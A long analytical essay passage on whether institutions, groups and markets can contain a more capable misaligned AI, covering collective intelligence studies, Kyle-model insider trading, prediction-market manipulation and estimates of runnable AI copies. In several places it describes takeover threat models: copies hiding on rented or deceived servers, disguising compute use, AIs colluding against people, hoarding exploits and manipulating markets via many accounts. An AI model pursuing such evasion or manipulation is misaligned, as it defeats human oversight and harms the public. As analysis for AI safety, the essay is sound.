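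*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test. First, 1,200 people worked alone on puzzles in which they assigned students to rooms, given the students' different preferences and rules such as keeping two of them apart. Some of these people then solved new puzzles, with 234 working alone and the rest in 196 groups of three that could chat by text. The easiest puzzle had six students, four rooms and two rules, and the hardest had eighteen students, eight rooms and eighteen rules.

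The study compared each group with three people of similar skill who had worked separately. Groups scored higher than a random member of the three, but slightly lower than the one who had scored highest in the first round. But on the hardest puzzle, groups were as fast as the person with the fastest record and earned more points per minute than any of the three. On simple puzzles, the most efficient individuals did better. Groups found good solutions faster on hard puzzles, while the time they spent searching longer than needed and agreeing to submit an answer stayed about the same at every difficulty. In 14% of cases, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the top scorers.

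"Per minute" here refers to elapsed time. A group of three uses three times as much labor per minute as one person, so these results do not show that groups solved the puzzles with the least labor. For an institution racing an adversary, though, elapsed time may matter more than labor.

Other tests of whether groups gain more on harder tasks have given mixed results. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) adapted the room puzzles for 85 people, mostly university students, and let group members see and hear one another. Working together improved scores on easy puzzles and reduced them on hard ones. But each group condition had only 21 people in seven groups, and the hard puzzles had only eight students to assign to rooms and eight rules. A 2020 study comparing pairs with individuals in a citizen-science project reached the conclusion stated in its title, *The cost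 of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*.

*The Task Space* helps explain the disagreement by testing 1,231 people on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six, at three levels of difficulty. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best individual in only 26%. Depending on the task, their performance ranged from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual's. In the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, the groups' advantage shrank as the game got harder.

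The best predictor of the groups' advantage was how easily answers could be checked. Groups did especially well at unscrambling anagrams, for example, and had less of an advantage when nobody could be sure whether a solution would work. Instructions can help too. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) found in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* that groups were most likely to beat their best member if they identified that person and built on their answer. But the best member is hard to identify when answers are hard to check.

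### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarize with a general intelligence factor. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes the first study, in which groups of three did five kinds of task, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and the highest individual intelligence (0.19), but predicted performance on a further complex task fairly well (0.52). Groups scored higher if their members took more equal turns speaking and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

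In a second study with 152 groups, the correlation with the further task was only 0.28. The 43% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a single factor would account for 20% of the variation in five tests even if they were completely unrelated. It would account for about 42% if every pair had a correlation of 0.27, the average in later data. Two tests with that correlation share only about 7% of their variation, so a group that is good at one task may well be mediocre at another.

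*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her coauthors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the collective factor partly or completely failed, while every attempt that involved Woolley's collaborators succeeded. Part of the dispute is about what the factor measures. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also found that it accounted for 40–50% of the variation in their three samples, but concluded that members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In the meta-analysis by Rowe and colleagues, the collective factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, and members' average intelligence at just 0.06. But the 0.06 figure came from five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation for average intelligence at about 0.28.

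*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a single collective intelligence factor. How well a group worked together predicted its score better than the members' skill did. Rowe and colleagues (2024) object that all 22 studies came from Woolley's research program and that the analysis left out less favorable work by others. Their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, favored two factors over one, but 29 groups are too few to settle the matter.

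Good teamwork probably matters beyond the talent of a group's members, but the evidence comes from small groups, most of which worked together for no more than an hour or two. That evidence gives little reason to think that an agency good at reviewing drugs would also be good at containing an unfamiliar adversary.

### Good rules against a stronger model

Experiments with people rarely pit a well-organized team against one much more capable mind. Han (2026) did this with language models in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, which describes an institution as four rules: who sees and reports what, which reports count as evidence, how the group updates its shared record, and how it presents that record to the decision-maker. At the FDA, these would correspond roughly to assigning reviewers, checking their findings, keeping the file, and writing a summary for the director.

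The main comparison was between teams of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, and Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times as large. In the first puzzle, each of sixteen cards held a clue to which of twelve answers was right, such as that answers E and K were wrong. Each copy of the small model saw a few cards and wrote down what they said. Under the rules, each entry then had to be checked against the original card. The valid entries went into one table, and another call to the model chose an answer from it.

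The larger model could draw on the same cards and the same number of calls, but had no such procedure for bringing the clues together. The small team beat it by 58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 44 to 72. Han also varied how completely the cards reached the team:

| Arrangement | Decisive clues that reached the table | Trials in which the table settled the answer | Correct answers |
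|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers, two cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Three workers, four cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Four workers, four different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The team in the first arrangement was also organized, but it did poorly because too few clues got through. Even the most intelligent model cannot deduce what is on a card it never receives.

The second set of puzzles involved bad evidence. In one, invalid reports entered the common pool. Teams that checked the reports were right every time, while models that reasoned repeatedly about the unchecked pool were never right. In another, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, and voting, repeated attempts and open debate all preserved the mistake. Teams of the small model that checked each report against its source beat the larger model by 68 points, with an interval of 55 to 81.

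Han then tested whether the check had to examine content, not just format, using a single report that contained a false clue in the correct format. Accuracy was 50 points higher with a content check than with a format check alone. An agency that only checks that forms are complete would presumably miss the same kind of error.

The benefits of organization were smaller in other settings. When later observations replaced earlier ones, three models scored 15, 15 and 30 points higher with rules for keeping a shared record up to date than with deliberately broken rules. Only the 30-point difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

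Han also simulated simple reporters who sometimes gave false reports for private gain, much like employees with their own aims. Auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%, and helped more than making the reporters' own information more accurate. But when audits could not distinguish false reports from true ones, punishment had no effect at any of four severity levels. When Han instead gave actual language models the opportunity to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so that experiment could not test whether audits deter a deceptive AI.

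Stronger models sometimes did not need the rules. Han gave three models puzzles that contained all the necessary information, but the models had to work out which observations were current, which experts were relevant or which reports to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from working rules compared with broken ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained something, and DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. Each combination of model and puzzle had only ten trials, and more capable models have appeared since. Institutions that mainly help people sort through information they already have are likely to lose that advantage first.

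More realistic tests gave mixed results. On questions that require facts from several passages, a hand-designed map of related topics found more of the relevant passages than a keyword search, and a trained ranking model found still more. Finding more of them did not clearly lead to better answers, and models did slightly worse when they received the same passages through the map instead of in a simple ordered list.

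The puzzle results generalize only partly to real institutions. The checking rule could compare every report with the exact card its author had seen, but real institutions seldom have such a reliable reference. An FDA statistician can compare a company's conclusions with its patient records, but the two will still match if someone invented the patients. Inspectors can make expensive visits to the clinics, but there may be no comparable check for a claim about what an AI system intends. The 58- and 68-point results also came from artificial puzzles against one fairly weak model, so they do not show how well an agency would do against a highly capable AI.

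The more general lesson about missing information is easier to trust, because it does not depend on how capable the model is. A regulator that holds confidential test results or can inspect a site may know things that its adversary cannot work out. But the winning teams in these experiments consisted entirely of copies of a small AI model following good rules, and an adversary that can run copies could adopt the same rules.

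## How markets combine knowledge that nobody holds in full

Markets combine what people know without anyone having to decide who reports to whom or which facts go up the chain, as someone must in an organization. Buyers and sellers act on what they know, and their trades move prices that everyone can see. The same openness lets a trader with better information profit at the others' expense, and may let one with enough money mislead them.

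### Hayek's tin

In the classic account, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagines that tin has become scarcer somewhere in the world, perhaps because a mine has closed or someone has found a profitable new use for the metal. The price rises, and a canning company that doesn't know why starts using less tin. If it switches to another material, that material becomes more expensive too, so its other users also economize. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

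In arguing against central planning, Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he said an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows that a machine is idle. Such facts change constantly, and they lose much of their value when statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality. The people who know these facts therefore have to make the decisions, or at least take part in them. They also need to know how scarce everything else has become, and prices condense that information into a few numbers.

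Unlike voters, participants in the tin market answer only the questions their own business raises, such as whether a particular factory can do without tin. Their influence depends on how much they buy or sell, so rich participants have more influence, whether or not they know more.

Hayek thought it "very significant" that users of tin need not know why it is scarce. This helps coordinate production, but it is a weakness when the aim is to restrain an adversary. A price rise looks the same whether a mine has flooded or someone is stockpiling tin for a harmful purpose, so somebody still has to investigate the cause.

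### Why prices cannot contain everything

Investigating costs money, and this limits how much a price can reveal. Suppose it costs $1,000 to study a company, and its share price already reflects everything the study would find. Nobody could earn back the $1,000, so nobody would do the study. But then the price would reflect none of those findings, and the first person to study the company could make a profit. Grossman and Stiglitz set out this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980).

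They resolve it with a model in which prices are only partly informative. Some traders pay for information, and the rest just watch the price. Random changes in the supply of the asset also move the price, so the watchers cannot work out exactly what the informed traders know. More people buy information until doing so is no better than watching. At that point, the share of the information that is missing from the price is

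(e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*,

where *c* is the cost of the information, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* compares the variation that the information explains with the variation nobody can predict. If *n* = 1 and *ac* = 0.05, the price misses about 10.5% of the information. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5.1%.

AI that makes research cheaper should therefore make prices more informative, as long as many traders can buy the AI. But the model has many informed traders, each too small to affect the price, so it doesn't cover an AI with unique knowledge.

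### One trader who knows far more

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, analyzed a market with a single well-informed trader. The simplest version has one round of trading:

1. An asset has a true value *v*, drawn from a bell curve with mean *p*₀ and standard deviation σ_v. Only one trader, the insider, knows *v*.
2. Other people, called noise traders, buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. Their total order *u* has mean zero and standard deviation σ_u.
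3. The insider chooses an order *x* without knowing *u*.
4. A market maker, who takes the other side of every trade, sees only the total *x* + *u*. Competition forces the market maker to set the price equal to the asset's expected value, given that total.

The insider knows that a larger order will move the price further, and the market maker knows that the insider is reasoning this way. Kyle showed that there is only one equilibrium in which both follow linear rules:

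*x* = β(*v* − *p*₀), with β = σ_u / σ_v

*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*), with λ = σ_v / (2σ_u).

Suppose a share's value has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation (σ_v) of $10, and noise traders' total order has a standard deviation (σ_u) of 1,000 shares. The insider buys 100 shares for every dollar by which the true value exceeds $100, and the market maker raises the price by half a cent for every share in the total order. If the share is worth $110, the insider buys 1,000. Noise traders' orders average zero, so the expected price is $105 and the insider's expected profit is 1,000 × $5 = $5,000. Buying 2,000 shares would raise the expected price to $110 and leave no expected profit. Buying either 500 or 1,500 shares would earn an expected $3,750.

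The market maker moves the price only halfway because the insider's orders and the noise traders' orders vary equally, each with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. On average, half of any total order reflects information and half is noise. The price therefore reveals half of the insider's information, in the sense that seeing it reduces the variance of the true value from 100 to 50. The typical error in estimating that value falls only from $10 to about $7.07.

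Averaged over all possible values, the insider's expected profit is

½ × σ_v × σ_u,

which is again $5,000 here. If the insider's knowledge becomes twice as valuable, so that σ_v is $20, the profit doubles and the price still reflects half the information. Twice as much noise trading also doubles the profit, because it lets the insider hide larger orders.

Prices reflect more of an insider's information when trading continues. In the multi-round version of Kyle's model, the insider spreads out the orders and the information enters the price gradually. In the limit of continuous trading, the price reflects all of the insider's information by the end. But this requires an insider who wants to profit from that asset and keeps trading on what it knows.

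A misaligned AI might have better uses for its knowledge than trading on it. Suppose it finds a flaw in a bank's software. Betting against the bank's shares would lower their price and alert everyone that something was wrong. If the AI would rather keep the flaw for a later attack, it can choose not to trade, and the share price will not reflect the flaw. Prices reflect an actor's private knowledge only if the actor trades on it, and much of what an adversary knows may not concern any traded asset.

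### Rival insiders and obedient copies

If several insiders know the same thing, each has a reason to trade before the others use up the profit. Solving Kyle's equations for *n* identical insiders who choose their orders separately, the share of their information that enters the price is *n*/(*n* + 1). Their joint profit is √*n*/(*n* + 1) × σ_v × σ_u. With the same numbers as before, this gives:

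| Competing insiders | Information in the price | Joint profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $4,714 | $2,357 |
| 9 | 90% | $3,000 | $333 |
| 99 | 99% | $995 | $10 |

Each insider would be better off if they all traded less, but any one of them could then gain by trading a little more. As a result, trading by ninety-nine competing insiders reveals almost everything they know.

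If one owner runs ninety-nine copies of an AI that all hold the same information, the owner wants to maximize their joint profit. That profit is highest when the copies' orders add up to what a single insider would have ordered. The copies can place those orders through separate accounts without changing the price, because the market maker sees only the total. The price therefore reflects only 50% of the information, as it would with a single insider, however many copies there are. That share depends on how many traders with separate interests hold the information.

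Trading algorithms may collude even when they have separate owners. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders run by algorithms that learn by trial and error. Hao Yang's slides on the paper (2025) describe the setup as a repeated, generalized version of Kyle's game. The algorithms learned to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to, so regulators looking for evidence of an agreement would find none. Prices also became less informative. These were simple learning algorithms in a simulated market, so the result shows that such collusion is possible, but not how common it will be.

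### When a manipulator improves the price

The better-informed trader discussed so far wanted to make money. An adversary may instead want to mislead people with a false price, and prediction markets are an obvious target. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents can be read as a probability of about 62%.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that attempts to manipulate a prediction market's price can backfire. Their Kyle-style model includes a trader who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. This manipulator's orders carry no information about the event, so they are extra noise, and anyone with information can profit from them. The prospect of that profit draws in more informed traders.

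Using Kyle's numbers, suppose becoming informed costs $3,000. One insider earns $5,000 before that cost, but two would earn only $2,357 each, so only one person becomes informed. If the possibility of manipulation raises the standard deviation of uninformed orders from 1,000 shares to 2,000, these profits double. Two insiders now earn $4,714 each, which covers the cost, but three would earn only $2,887 each, which doesn't. A second insider therefore enters, and the share of private information reflected in the price rises from half to two-thirds.

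Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* explains that the prospect of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average. A particular manipulator can still move a particular price, especially if other traders underestimate how much the manipulator wants to. At other times they will overestimate it. An average improvement may be little comfort to someone who relies on one price for an important decision, and Hanson says that the theory gives no absolute guarantee.

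Early experiments mostly supported the theory. In one, some traders earned a bonus for higher prices, and the other traders adjusted for this bias. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid some traders to influence the forecasts of outsiders watching the price. The manipulators tried but did not make those forecasts less accurate. In both experiments, however, the manipulators bore any losses from their trades.

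Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) removed that restraint in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Eight traders each received a private clue, correct two-thirds of the time, about whether an asset was worth 100 or nothing. In most rounds there was also a manipulator who knew the answer, held a third of all the money, and earned more when the forecasters watching the market invested more in the wrong outcome. Trading losses did not reduce the manipulator's pay. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had more cash. In the sessions with manipulators it was 0.02. The researchers ran only one session of twenty rounds for each setup and deliberately favored the manipulator, but a misaligned AI might have the same advantages.

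The effects of attacks on real markets can also last. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on the website Manifold. They pushed some prices up by five percentage points and others down by five, and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered prices was 10 points at first, about 7.5 after a week, and still 5.6 after sixty days. One likely reason is that traders took the new price as evidence. Within a week, prices recovered 33% of the way in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the others. They recovered 47% of the way where the forecasting site Metaculus had a separate estimate and 23% elsewhere, though that difference was only weakly significant.

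Those markets had 27 traders on average, and users could donate their winnings to charity but not keep them. A smaller follow-up, in which users could withdraw their money, gave similar results. Markets with more money at stake are harder to move, but the people who want to move them may also have more money. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated the cost of shifting a price by five points on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and divided it by the chance that journalists would then cite the market. The result was roughly $0.7 million to $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because obscure markets are cheaper to move but rarely make the news. The estimate is based on the trading that normally accompanies such price changes, so an actual attack might cost more or less.

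Hanson and Oprea's argument therefore depends on informed traders who have enough money to oppose the manipulator and who trust their own information more than the price. It is weakest when the manipulator is rich, doesn't mind losing money, and has better information than everyone else. In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham study such a manipulator, who pretends to have received very favorable information, and propose limiting how far one trade can move the price. But limits on traders can also make prices less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in 2024 PredictIt, which capped each trader's investment at $850, was less accurate than exchanges without such a cap. That result is based on the 2024 election, but it fits Kyle's model, because a cap also restricts the traders who know the most.

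An adversary might not need to move a market's price to worsen the decisions based on it. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who merely suspected manipulation relied too little on accurate prices and chose worse policies.

### The Polymarket trader of 2024

In October 2024, Polymarket's odds of Donald Trump winning the presidential election rose from about 50% to 61%, well above what the polls suggested. Semafor reported that one French trader had bet $45 million on Trump. Many people suspected that someone was trying to make Trump's campaign look stronger than it was.

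The trader, who called himself Théo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he only wanted to make money. *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes how he used several accounts and many small trades to keep the price from rising while he bought. One account made more than 450 bets in ten hours. A manipulator would have wanted the price to rise, so his trading looks much more like that of Kyle's insider, who hides his orders among everyone else's. The Block reported that Polymarket's own investigation found no evidence of manipulation.

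Théo also thought the polls were wrong because some Trump supporters would not admit their preference. According to Quartz's *The Polymarket 'Trump Whale' made almost $50 million betting on the election*, he relied on surveys that asked people whom they expected their neighbors to vote for. Trump won, and estimates of Théo's profit range from almost $50 million to $85 million.

One election is weak evidence of whether 61% was a better forecast than 50%, because a Trump win was only 1.22 times as likely at a true probability of 61% as at 50%. Before the result, outsiders also could not easily tell whether the price had risen because of better research or because of one man's money. Even Polymarket had to contact the trader to find out who he was.

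Such markets may also combine the knowledge of fewer people than their size suggests. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the top 1% of Polymarket accounts provide 79.2% of the money, and one person can own several accounts. An AI could also open many accounts and use profits from good information in one market to pay for manipulation in another.

### Could one AI match the whole market?

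An AI that forecasts better than a market price on a few questions has not matched everything the market does. Economists have argued for a century about whether any single planner could match it. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not calculate rationally, because without market prices for materials and machines it could not compare the costs of different ways of making things. According to Econlib, Hayek went further than Mises, arguing that even perfectly motivated planners and workers would lack the necessary information.

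The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising them wherever goods ran short. In a 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*, he claimed that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and called the market a computing device from the pre-electronic age.

In his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how hard it would be to compute a plan for the Soviet economy. He treated planning as a linear program, which means choosing quantities that maximize some total within fixed limits. The number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, and Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables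 in one minute. But a useful plan must also distinguish between, say, shoes in Moscow this week and shoes in Omsk next month. With a thousand times as many variables, the calculation would take 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which is roughly 60,000 years.

More computing power would remove much of this obstacle. A machine ten million times faster than Shalizi's desktop would need about two days, if the work divided perfectly among its processors. Making the plan another thousand times more detailed would raise that to about 190 million years, but a planner could settle for an approximate answer, since markets don't find the exact optimum either.

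Even with a faster computer, someone has to notice the idle machine and report it. This may be where AI differs most from the computer that Lange had in mind, because copies of an AI could work in thousands of factories and offices, learn local details on the job, and share them without reducing them to statistics. The AI would still need to compare the importance of a machine in one town with that of a truck in another. Hayek argued that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices to do this, but the AI could calculate them internally. Most of all, it would need access to these workplaces, which people can refuse.

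People may also have reasons to lie. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and either might value it more. No trading rule can ensure that they trade exactly when both could gain while also giving both a reason to be honest, letting them take part voluntarily, and working without an outside subsidy. The theorem applies to markets as well as to an AI planner, however fast the planner thinks. An AI could sometimes get around it by watching what people do instead of asking them, which again depends on access.

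Much of this knowledge does not exist until people act, which is the Hayekian objection that holds up best as computers improve. A manufacturer may not know how cheaply it can make something until a competitor forces it to try, and customers often don't know what they would give up for a product until they have to choose. Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering such facts. An AI could run its own experiments and simulate some of the results, but computing power would speed up the analysis much more than the experiments themselves. The AI would still have to wait for many real results, and people's preferences might change in the meantime.

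A market's abilities depend on its rules as well as its members' intelligence. Aldridge describes a 1993 study by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which computer programs bid at random but could not trade at a loss. The programs captured almost as much of the possible gains from trade as people did. To get a market's benefits, an AI could adopt the same rules and have copies of itself trade with one another, though they could pool only the knowledge they had collected.

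An adversary rarely needs to replace the market. Anyone can read a price, so a misaligned AI can use the knowledge of millions of traders without knowing how they got it. If it needs tin, it can buy it at the market price, and the sellers need not know what the tin is for.

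## How many copies an AI can run, and how fast they work

An AI that sent copies of itself into thousands of factories and offices would need enough computers to run them all, and the hardware would also limit how fast each copy could think. Both limits can be roughly estimated from public data, but for current and near-future systems, estimates of the number of copies range from about 200,000 to nearly two billion.

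### Karnofsky's forecast of several hundred million copies

The basic sum is a division:

number of copies = available computing power / computing power one copy needs.

Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training a model takes so many of them that a company that has just finished has enough computers to run a great many copies. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out how many for the first AI able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer:

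1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
3. The computing that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of work, or some 300 million copies running for a year each.

That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky added that the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so there might be billions of them.

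This was a forecast for a system that might exist around 2036. Its inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For example, the figure used for the computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. At the central estimate, the same computers would run about 32 million copies.

The post also answers some common objections. People could switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expected the copies to find safe ones, perhaps by renting them from people they had paid or deceived, or by making a company's computers look busy with ordinary work. Rival companies and governments would also have AI, but Karnofsky replied that this would not help if all the AI systems cooperated against people. The post assumes this cooperation from the start and leaves the reasons for it to later essays, so the reply depends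 on that assumption.

In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put little weight on the number of copies, because one running copy may not resemble one person. They still expect there to be many copies soon after the capability is developed, because a company can start another copy of a trained model in minutes, while raising and educating a person takes decades.

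A sudden workforce of this size would also be hard to put to use. Someone has to divide the work and combine the results, and many products need factories, trials and permits before they are worth anything.

### The same sum with 2026 figures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Later models have probably used more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At 300 billion FLOP per token, a copy that produces 35 tokens a second needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second. The compute used to train Grok 4 could therefore run one such copy for 5 × 10¹³ seconds, or 1.6 million copies for a year.

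That is about 200 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, because the training run is 2,000 times smaller than the one in the forecast but each copy needs a tenth as much computing power. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would close the 2,000-fold gap in just under five years.

An adversary would not be limited to the computers that trained it, if it could get access to others. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The model in the calculation is Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5 was at its release. Dividing by 35 tokens a second gives the number of copies that could run at once:

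| Text each copy must take in per request | Total output per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

A copy that must keep track of a long project therefore costs about forty times as much to run as one that answers short questions. Work against an institution, such as studying its rules or searching its software for flaws, would often require the more expensive kind of copy.

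No single company controls all these chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is roughly a tenth of the world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million. A tenth of the world's computing power is about a quarter of the Blackwell fleet, so one company might have run between 4 million and 140 million copies if it had used its chips for nothing else. Much of the remaining computing power lies outside the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

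### How many workers the copies are worth

Converting these counts of running copies into numbers of workers takes another step. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a model's token were worth as much as a person's, GPT-5's daily output would have equaled a workday of thinking by about 80 million people.

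But models often need more tokens than people do. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which works out to 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. Dividing by those figures gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

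Other counts differ just as widely. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, whereas 19 trillion tokens a day would keep more than 6 million copies busy at 35 tokens a second. They may have counted sets of weights in computer memory, each of which can serve hundreds of users at once. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026, each working a 40-hour week. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, if they run on cheap models.

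These figures apply only to work the models can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Running a million copies of a model doesn't fill a gap in its abilities, though an adversary can choose plans that avoid the gap.

### How fast the numbers grow

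Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends to estimate the growth of effective computing power, which is hardware capacity adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years of such growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough to run more copies for each one running today than there are people in the world.

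Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold a year forever, but even if it stayed flat, the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

Prices have fallen faster than that. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from that report, in which scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents in mid-2026. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that the price of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast.

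Multiplying the thirteenfold fall by DeepMind's tenfold growth would double-count better hardware and algorithms, which contribute to both. Other estimates of the fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put it at five- to tenfold a year, while Epoch AI has also given a range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

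*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices and gets a very different result. Adjusted for quality, the price of AI services roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because token use by models that reason at length grew faster than the price per token fell.

These findings are compatible because Roodman tracks the lowest price of reaching a score that was once impressive, while Zhu tracks what buyers pay per task as they move to models that reason longer. An adversary could therefore expect to run enormous numbers of copies at last year's level of ability, but far fewer at the current best. Genewein and colleagues point out that last year's level may not be enough for attack and defense.

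The number of chips is growing more slowly than prices are falling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. If computers are that scarce, a misaligned AI that secretly ran millions of extra copies on its developer's machines would have to take capacity from paying customers, and somebody might notice.

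### Why speed is different from number

Ten thousand copies of an AI working at human speed can read ten thousand documents in the time a person reads one, but they can't finish a single long chain of reasoning any sooner than one copy can unless each copy works faster.

Current models are somewhat faster than people by this measure. A person's 380 words a minute is about 8 tokens a second, while the leading models that Epoch AI checked in spring 2026 produced roughly 30 to 60, about four to seven times as many. A copy can also work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. But a model that uses more tokens on a task loses some of this advantage. If GPT-5 had to write a million tokens one after another for a task that takes a person an hour, it would take five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second. In practice, much of the total is text the model reads, which is far faster than writing. Genewein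 and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds.

An adversary with a fixed supply of chips could, to some extent, run fewer copies of an AI to make each one faster. To produce each token, a chip must fetch the AI's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve many users at once. In Epoch AI's idealized model of a rack of 72 chips, total output stops growing at about 870 simultaneous users with short requests, and adding more users only makes each one wait longer. Even a single copy can run no faster than the hardware can do one step after another.

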